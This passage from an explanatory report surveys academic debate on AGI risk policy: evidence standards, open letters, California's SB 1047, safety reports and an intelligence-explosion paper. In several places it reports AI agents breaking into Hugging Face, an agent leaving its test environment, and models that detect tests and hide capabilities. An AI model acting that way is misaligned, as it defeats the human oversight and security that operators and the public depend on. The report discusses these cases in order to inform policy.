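The essay uses pandemics to show how little governments prepare. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year, which would come to about $8–16 billion worldwide. Governments did not pay for it, and even since Covid they have funded only a fraction of what is needed.

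This supports the claim that resilience can be cheap, but also shows how hard it is to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation. If so, a government that still hasn't prepared for the next pandemic seems unlikely to spend heavily on defences against AI agents, whose break-ins have so far done no known harm to ordinary people. Licensing a handful of companies might be politically easier.

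Resilience is also less useful against a disaster that nobody recovers from. A hospital with paper records and spare generators can survive a cyberattack and improve its defences afterwards, but there is no obvious equivalent for a permanent loss of control over AI. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them a low priority. A government could build resilience and address these risks too, since checking DNA orders does not prevent it from auditing AI companies.

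The break-ins of summer 2026 have narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe their position as a middle ground between computer security specialists and AI safety researchers, and say that some of their views on safety have changed. Like the earlier *Science* paper, they call for companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also suggest standards for how AI companies govern themselves as one way to control the pace of development.

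### How much evidence governments should demand

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Dawn Song and Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies against it. The group set four milestones:

1. a list of the ways AI could cause harm
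2. research on how much AI adds to each risk
3. a list of possible policies
4. a plan that matches policies to different circumstances.

The second milestone matters because some dangers exist without AI. A chatbot adds little danger by giving someone a poison recipe already available in any university library, but it may add a lot by helping with the difficult steps that the books leave out.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that governments that demand too much of it before acting may never get it. They think the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Harms to society are also harder to measure in a laboratory than a model's score on a test.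 And some disasters are not preceded by smaller ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers took those flights as a reason to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

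They list fifteen such measures, including registration of powerful systems, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. Britain and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. The strict standard in the 2024 proposal applies only to highly committal policies, and the proposal also supports a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what regulators should do about any of these. They also find the milestones too vague to be useful, since a detailed public database of AI risks existed before the proposal and arguably met the first one.

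Some researchers belong to more than one side. Song signed both the *Science* paper and the evidence-based proposal, and David Krueger co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the reply. Someone can consistently want governments to have the power to halt AI development and want strong evidence before they use it.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco companies, which spent decades insisting that the science was unsettled. The comparison is only partly convincing. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry denied it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AGI. The comparison is stronger where companies withhold information, because AI companies, like tobacco companies before them, may know more about their products' dangers than the public does.

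They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li had co-founded the start-up World Labs. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers of a political article should have had this information. But industry ties don't show that the argument is wrong, and they don't predict a researcher's views very well, since some of the professors who signed the *Science* paper had also founded or advised AI companies, as that paper discloses.

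A high standard of evidence can also delay action on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser to a Stanford research centre, who opposed action on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. Researchers who work on discrimination and on loss of control therefore share an interest in rules that force companies to disclose more, although they have often disagreed with each other.

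### The argument that AGI is a distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. The paper's listed authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, responded within days that the letter raised the wrong concerns.

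Some researchers argued that people and companies are already causing harm with AI. They said companies exploit the workers who label their data, take other people's writing and pictures without consent, flood the internet with synthetic media and concentrate power in a few hands. In their view, warnings about powerful digital minds distract from these harms. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what they build.

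Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe such criticisms of the letter as some of the most deeply felt. They say the exchange made many more people aware of the tension between two overlapping research communities, AI ethics and AI safety.

Part of the argument is about blame. Suppose a city buys cheap software to detect benefit fraud, and it wrongly cuts off 4,000 families. A headline that says "AI cuts off 4,000 families" leaves out the officials who bought the software and the company that sold it. Gebru and Bender's group think that stories about machines with their own goals obscure human responsibility in the same way, on a larger scale. They are right about the software, but the point doesn't show that AI agents can't get out of control, since the company that built the agents would be responsible for that too.

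*Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) goes further and treats existential risk as speculative ideology. It argues that after 60 years there was no sign of recursive self-improvement or of AI strategically working against people, while job losses, bias and concentrated power were visible everywhere. Since then, the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research have made it harder to claim that there is no sign of either, though they are not examples of a rebellion or of full recursive self-improvement.

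Bengio and colleagues deny that anyone has to choose between addressing present and future harms. They write that the two often have similar causes and solutions, and the budget they want for safety research also covers bias. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. People can care about both, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them.

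### Whether the fear of AGI helps companies

Critics also suspect that warnings about AGI benefit the companies that issue them. An executive who says his product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. He can then offer to write the safety rules himself. In the October 2023 Axios poll, most computer science professors thought company leaders were disingenuous in calling for regulation.

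*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each step of the argument that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI and thereby distracts from present harms. Investment and talk of existential risk did increase together, but ChatGPT could explain both, since it showed investors that AI could make money and researchers how fast it was improving. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, present harms wouldn't necessarily get less attention as a result. The paper takes more seriously the claim that executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could well distract from the harm their companies are doing.

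Whether a warning is true also doesn't depend on whether it is useful to a company. A fire-alarm manufacturer profits when people worry about fires, but fires are still a real danger. The possible profit is a good reason not to let the manufacturer write the building code. For AI, it is a reason to examine who would gain from a particular rule. A licence that costs $50 million to obtain would be a minor expense for a frontier lab, but it would keep out a university or a new competitor.

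A focus on AGI could crowd out other concerns in research as well as in politics. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should stop organising itself around AGI. They describe six traps that the idea makes worse. In one, the "illusion of consensus", researchers seem to share a goal because they use the same word, though one laboratory might mean a machine that makes scientific discoveries and another a cheap replacement for office workers. In another, the promise of a general system lets people put off deciding what it is for and how to tell whether it works.

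They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead. Doctors and patients could discuss a goal like "detect this cancer a year earlier", and anyone could check whether it was met. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

The proposal that universities stop pursuing AGI is about science. Researchers have reason to support it whether they think AGI would kill everyone or consider it a meaningless slogan. But the danger would remain if companies kept pursuing AGI.

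### An experiment on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. All of them then reported how much various AI risks concerned them.

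*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. Overall, participants remained more worried about present harms.

Because the headlines were randomly assigned, this is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. But participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also give every risk a high rating, and people may answer very differently when they have to pick one worry, as the gap between the AI Impacts and University College London surveys showed.

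Lawmakers have to choose which issues to take up. A parliamentary committee on technology might have three researchers and time for eight inquiries a year. If it adds one on AGI, it has to drop another, perhaps one on discrimination by hiring software, even if every member still thinks that discrimination is a terrible problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly points out that the experiment leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

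Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay on the safety movement that many people express concern about AI when asked, but only about half a per cent of Americans name AI or other technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls. They also observe that the break-ins by AI agents got only a tiny fraction of the news coverage that Coxon's resignation later received, even though the break-ins had happened and his prediction might never come true.

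Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation suggests that this was not distraction, though it looks like it. They say the break-ins got little coverage because hacks are in the news every day and this one did not hurt ordinary people. The coverage of Coxon came later, so it can't have kept the break-ins out of the news. Some readers may even have first heard about them through it.

Commentators also disagree about how much attention politicians give to AI safety fears. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, a commentary on technology policy, complains that these fears "completely hijacked" policy conversations about AI in September 2026. But Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, reported in mid-September that the warnings had produced almost no substantive response in Washington. If they were right, AGI can't yet have taken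 up much of American lawmakers' time, and Congress could be neglecting both discrimination and the risk of extinction.

Counting hearings, bills and regulators' staff would better test the distraction argument. After each wave of warnings about existential risk, inquiries into subjects such as hiring software and face recognition should become rarer if the warnings draw attention away from present harms, and more common if they make politicians more interested in AI generally.

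### Measures that both sides accept

The people in these disputes agree on more than their arguments suggest. The table compares the *Science* paper, the reply by Casper and colleagues, and the evidence-based proposal as they describe it.

| Measure | *Science* paper | Casper and colleagues | Evidence-based proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful systems | Required by law | Required by law | Supports a registry, regulators' role unclear |
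| Incident reporting | Required by law | Required by law | Supports it, regulators' role unclear |
| Outside testing | Auditors with full access from the start | Independent assessments with a written report | Supports testing, regulators' role unclear |
| Licences, or a power to halt development | Governments should be ready to use them | Not among the fifteen measures | Presumably only with strong evidence |

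Those who focus on present harms want several of the same things. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors asked for disclosure of training data, which would help investigators learn why a system rejects women's job applications or whether it has learned from virology papers. A whistleblower could also reveal either problem.

Researchers who support the same general policy can still disagree about its details. If a law requires companies to report "serious incidents", somebody has to decide whether that means a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition, an AI agent that leaves its test environment, or both. Outside testers also have limited time, and a team that spends six months checking whether a model can copy itself has less time to check whether it gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect. The dispute over whether AGI risk distracts from present harms could therefore resume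 within a regulator that both sides had asked for.

The two sides disagree more clearly about who has the burden of proof. Suppose a company wants to train a far more powerful system than any before. Outsiders have tested its current model for a year and found nothing alarming, but they can't rule out that the new one will be dangerous. Under the *Science* paper's proposal, the company would have to wait until it could make a convincing case that the system was safe. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, the government would have to let the company go ahead unless it could justify intervening on grounds that reasonable opponents would accept. Better disclosure might eventually settle whether the system is dangerous, but someone has to decide what the company may do until then.

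## Open letters, testimony and advisory reports

Researchers on both sides of these disputes have also tried to influence governments directly by signing open letters, campaigning for and against a bill, speaking to members of Congress and helping write government-commissioned reports. A signature is different evidence from a survey answer because a professor who signs a text may have to defend it to colleagues, students and employers.

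### From research to prohibition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked for more research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. More than 150 people signed it at first, including academics from Cambridge, Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and MIT. Russell co-wrote an accompanying twelve-page list of research topics. The topics included how to check that a system does what its designers specified, and whether people could still correct a system they had built wrongly. The list ended with Microsoft computer scientist Eric Horvitz's concern that people might one day lose control of superintelligent machines after an "intelligence explosion", a sudden acceleration of AI progress.

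The letter did not call for any restrictions, so people with very different views could sign it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used it to look for common ground between those who saw superintelligent AI as a serious danger and those, like Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was hurting the field's reputation by dwelling on that danger. Etzioni signed it, and the following year he published his survey and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

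The institute's letter of March 2023 went much further. It asked companies for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bengio and Russell signed it. LeCun said he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. Hinton did not sign because he was still a vice-president at Google and did not want to criticise AI companies in public until he had left. He resigned soon afterwards so that he could speak freely about the dangers, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS recalls in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026).

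By the end of May, Hinton was one of the best-known signatories of a new statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. More than 100 professors of AI had signed the statement by the time it was published.

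The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and mentions AI professors at Chinese universities. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. They noted that no Meta leader had signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

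In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with politicians, religious figures and celebrities. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, but they did not sign this one, which called for a ban that would have restricted their companies. Because researchers are so divided, a ban on those terms could last for decades.

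| Date | What signatories asked for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | Researchers and funders |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on training the most powerful systems | Companies, or governments if companies refused |
| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | Nobody named |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Nobody named, but only governments could enforce it |

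The demands grew stronger over the decade, although the May 2023 statement was less demanding than the letter two months earlier. This is weak evidence that academics in general came to want more, because the Future of Life Institute published three of the four texts, and the trend partly reflects what that campaigning organisation decided to ask for. Still, some very prominent computer scientists signed a call for a ban in 2025, whereas ten years earlier the common request was for research.

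### What a list of names leaves out

It is hard to say what share of the field the "more than 100 professors of AI" who signed made up. One hundred signatures would be 5 per cent if the world had 2,000 professors of AI in 2023, and 1 per cent if it had 10,000. Those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have heard of the statement before it came out.

Some professors also don't sign letters they agree with, because they dislike the organisers, object to one word, worry about their jobs or reputations, or never sign letters. Hinton's missing signature in March 2023, for example, did not mean he was unconcerned.

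The organisers of the extinction statement wrote in a preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, according to a longer quotation in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. A professor who is privately worried but thinks her colleagues would laugh at her may speak up once she sees that a hundred of them have signed. The statement could therefore have made existing concern more visible without increasing it.

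Short texts attract more signatures partly because they leave out what people would argue about. One signatory of the extinction statement might have wanted an international treaty and another a bigger research budget. Even the comparison with pandemics is open to interpretation, since governments spend very little on preventing them. The statement is good evidence that these professors considered the risk plausible, but it contains no date for AGI and no policy, so it can't show whether they thought the danger was near or what they wanted governments to do.

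### The fight over California's SB 1047

Academics also disagreed about a much more specific proposal, California's Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, more than any university could afford.

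The final version required companies that developed such models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state. It also protected whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then caused a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

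Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter supporting California's SB 1047 in August 2024. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it covered only the largest models. The big companies had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. The professors argued that the bill mainly made those promises legally binding, and that a company that found this unbearable was admitting it had not meant what it promised.

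Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued against the bill in *Fortune* the same month. She accepted that its supporters meant well, but thought it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She argued that a company that could be sued over a stranger's misuse might stop publishing models for anyone to download. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, because few programmers would build on a model that someone else could switch off. In her view, university researchers and students would suffer most, because they can't afford to train such models. Faculty members and students at the University of California made a similar case in an open letter, and doubted that anyone could yet predict a model's dangers reliably enough to make developers legally responsible for doing so.

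The two sides often seemed to contradict each other on what the bill would do to universities because they were talking about different effects. A Berkeley professor, for example, might have downloaded a free model that cost Meta $150 million to train and spent $20,000 adapting it to read medical scans. Her work would have been far below the bill's limits, as its supporters said. But if the bill had led Meta to stop releasing its models, she would have had nothing to adapt, as Li feared. Whether Meta would have stopped depended on how its lawyers would have interpreted "reasonable care", and computer scientists had no special expertise in predicting that.

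The objection to the shutdown requirement was weaker. By the time the legislature voted, the requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down the copy on the professor's computer. But this limit also weakened the supporters' case, because a dangerous model could not be recalled once thousands of people had downloaded it.

None of this required Li or her colleagues to think catastrophe was impossible. A professor could have shared Bengio's estimate of the risk and opposed the bill because it would hurt university research, or thought the risk tiny and supported the bill because the burden fell on a few rich companies. The dispute therefore tells us little about how many academics fear AGI, but it is quite good evidence that general support for regulation, like that of the 79 per cent of professors who wanted a public regulator in 2023,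 can give way to disagreement over legal liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that a large model might be used only for low-risk tasks such as answering customers' questions.

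He then asked Li to help lead an expert group on what the state should do instead. The other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, took no position on particular bills. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report harmful incidents, that outsiders assess the risks, and that whistleblowers be protected. It also advised the state to consider more than computing power when deciding which companies to cover, which was similar to Newsom's own complaint.

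In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most of its provisions had been in SB 1047. It mainly left out the liability that Li had objected to, and what remained was close to the "process rules" that Casper and colleagues favour. Academics who had opposed each other a year earlier could both claim some credit for the law.

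### Reports that do not recommend policies

Governments also ask academics to summarise the evidence. The largest effort is the International AI Safety Report, which thirty countries commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio leads the report, and ninety-six experts worked on the first edition, published in January 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026.

The experts who worked on the 2026 edition come from nearly every side of the arguments in the previous two sections. They include Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will change the world slowly. Stephen Casper contributed, as did Rishi Bommasani, whose proposal for evidence-based policy Casper had criticised. Other contributors were Conitzer and Thomas Dietterich, the latter of whom had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he found its questions slanted.

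The report describes what is known and, where experts disagree, sets out the range of opinion, because authors like these can't give one estimate of AGI risk that they all believe. The first edition, for example, explained that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It also presented a range of possibilities for the speed of future progress, from slow to extremely rapid.

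The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence an "evidence dilemma". Narayanan would probably emphasise the burden of unnecessary measures and Bengio the danger of waiting, but both can accept the description.

Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* notes that the report's 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, although its authors hope it will start serious conversations among policymakers. Bengio told the publication that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". How much risk to accept is a political choice that evidence alone can't settle. Leaving out recommendations also has a practical benefit, because governments that want very different laws can all use the report. Even so, the United States withheld its support from the 2026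 edition.

Being named in an advisory report is weaker evidence of a researcher's views than signing an open letter. Bengio and Narayanan both reviewed *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, but according to its acknowledgements, reviewers only provided comments, so the text does not represent their views.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has the narrower purpose of agreeing on what safety researchers should work on. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Bengio, Russell, Song and Andrew Yao were on the steering committee. Some contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

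They agreed on priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and making society more resilient. They made resilience a separate area after the first version in 2025, because growing misuse had convinced them that prevention would not be enough. This brings them somewhat closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

The group's priorities include loss of control. A model that can detect when it is being tested might hide its capabilities, so the group wants tests that still work on such a model. Companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and the group wants ways for people to check that this supervision is reliable. The priorities also include existing harms, such as AI-generated sexual images of children and chatbots that reinforce the delusions of vulnerable users.

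The contributors say the document is a scientific consensus and not a policy document. They still come close to a policy argument when they point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not help much unless companies have stronger incentives to use them. Calls for research still attract the broadest support, as they did in 2015. Rival companies and governments can all benefit from knowing how to test an AI system, and research does not require anyone to stop building them.

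### Hinton's briefing to Congress

Academics have to be more specific about what they want when they speak to lawmakers. Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Russell's proposals included a compulsory off switch for any AI system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Congress still had not passed such a rule three years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

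Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on AI on 16 September 2026. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, as speakers. SBS reports that nearly everyone who came was a Democrat and that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that the event was not a formal hearing, so nobody testified under oath or took minutes. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards.

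Asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI, and that this would get out of control unless people slowed it down (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He added that "a lot of the researchers" now thought superintelligence was only a few years away, down from earlier forecasts of 30 or 50 years.

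The last claim is true if "a lot" means a substantial minority. Surveys of researchers have mostly asked about human-level AI, which is easier to reach than superintelligence, and the average forecast in December 2024 was still 2042. Press reports also blurred the difference between the two. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes Hinton's timeline as one for AGI, but NDTV Profit quotes him talking about superintelligence. His figure of a year was his own judgement, and none of these accounts explains how he reached it.

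Lawmakers had several bills to consider. According to Mint, the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, pause or shut off systems that pose serious risks. Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until safety rules existed. His proposal would burden companies far more than the Kill Switch Act, which would let them keep building, because it would stop their main business.

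Kennedy told reporters that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity would be enough to take it seriously, a simple form of the expected-loss argument. He also thought Congress was not ready to seek a global solution. When he tried to pass a different kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Twelve days after the briefing, Hinton and 21 co-authors published a longer and more careful argument about the same danger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Thirteen of the authors list a university. They include Bengio, Song, Barto and Jeff Clune, as well as academics from other fields, such as the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. The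 others include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Horvitz, whose worry about an intelligence explosion came at the end of the 2015 research list.

Here too, some of the academics have company ties. Korinek lists Anthropic as an affiliation alongside the University of Virginia, and Song is also Meta's vice-president of AI research, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything.

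Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build. Frontier labs employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level with running costs similar to today's systems, one company's computers could run the equivalent of "millions" of top researchers.

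Progress would then speed up only if the gain from more and faster AI researchers outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as the easy ones run out. Suppose each improvement doubles the AI workforce. If each one also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If each takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows.

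Economists summarise this race in a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. The first case above corresponds to an *r* of about 1.7 and the second to about 0.6. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

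Much could get in the way, and the paper is frank about it:

- **Computing power.** If experiments need more computing power in proportion to the size of the models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do might hold up everything else, and there is no good data on which jobs those would be.
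- **Time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are.
- **Data.** In a field like biology, AI may have to wait for the results of slow experiments.

The authors also write that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. This is more cautious than Hinton's remarks in Washington. *Axios* also stressed that the authors consider an explosion far from certain (Olson 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They write that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

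They expect three main dangers from a sudden acceleration. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and whoever had the best system could escape the usual checks on power. Their example of the first danger is that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person.

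They first ask governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is improving and how they divide their spending between people and computers. Those figures would help outsiders estimate *r* and see an explosion coming. They think some existing rules, including California's SB 53, either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure.

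They also want governments to prepare ways to slow the process down. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary on GovAI's website, describes these more bluntly than the paper does. It mentions auditors inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI's abilities may grow, and the option of shutting down dangerous experiments. Countries would also develop ways to check that others were obeying any agreement to slow down. Governments would prepare emergency plans for large job losses, international conflict or loss of control.

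The paper says governments "should consider" most of these measures, and it does not call for a ban. That probably made it easier for people from OpenAI and Anthropic to sign. It also warns that officials could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favourite. Hinton and Bengio had supported a prohibition on superintelligence less than a year earlier, so a researcher who signs a moderate text may also want stronger measures.

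The paper gives far more detail about its authors' views than the one-sentence extinction statement, because it covers whether the danger is plausible, how soon it might come and what governments should do. But it adds few new names. Hinton, Bengio, Song, Barto and Horvitz all signed the extinction statement, and the first three also co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks, so treating each letter and paper as separate evidence of academic concern would count the same people several times. The support from senior people at the companies is newer. Employees of those companies had published their own letter in July.

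Academics who disagreed with such warnings mostly spoke individually that autumn, LeCun and Jordan in interviews and Narayanan and Kapoor in essays. Interviews and essays carry fewer names than joint papers, so the number of signatures on each side can't show which view is more common in universities. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* says that LeCun did not help write the September paper, but does not say whether anyone had asked him to.

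## How university and company researchers differ

Three studies have compared university and company researchers' answers to the same questions. They give little support to the idea that the people who build AI fear it more than professors do, although the largest study probably reached few people at the frontier labs. A newspaper reader could easily conclude otherwise, because people from OpenAI and Anthropic put their names to the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, and some of that autumn's bluntest warnings came from company staff.

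### Estimates of the risk

In their October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents at universities with respondents at companies. Both groups gave a median of 5 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment. The table shows their median answers to the five-outcome question about HLMI. (The columns do not add up to 100, because each figure is a separate median.)

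| Effect of HLMI | University researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The company researchers were a little more hopeful about good outcomes but gave the worst outcome the same probability as the university researchers did. Extinction estimates differed more by where people had studied than by where they worked. The median was 10 per cent among those with a first degree from Asia and 5 per cent among those with one from Europe or North America. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them.

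The two groups may think differently despite their equal medians. Many people answer in round numbers, so both medians could be 5 even if 48 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other answered 10 or more.

AI Impacts also uses the comparison to check for bias in its sample. Company researchers are probably more likely than academics to recognise the survey team and guess that it will ask about extinction. If that attracted worried people to the survey, the company median should be higher than the university one, but it wasn't. This is mildly reassuring about bias, though the rounding could hide a moderate difference here too.

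Company researchers were less likely to take part in the survey. Grace's team looked up the employers of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that company staff were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Correcting for this would hardly change the overall median, since company and university researchers had the same median.

The bigger problem is that "company" covers everyone from a bank's fraud analyst to a researcher at OpenAI. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the December 2024 survey think it probably under-represents people at frontier labs, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues used to find participants. Somebody who joined Anthropic in 2021 and stopped publishing would not have been invited.

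This has little effect on the survey's results for the whole field. Even if frontier lab staff made up 5 per cent of AI researchers, the survey missed all of them, and they all put the risk at 10 per cent or more, including them would raise the share of researchers giving at least that number only from 51 to about 53 per cent. But the same problem means the survey can't be used to compare professors with the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

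### Trust in companies

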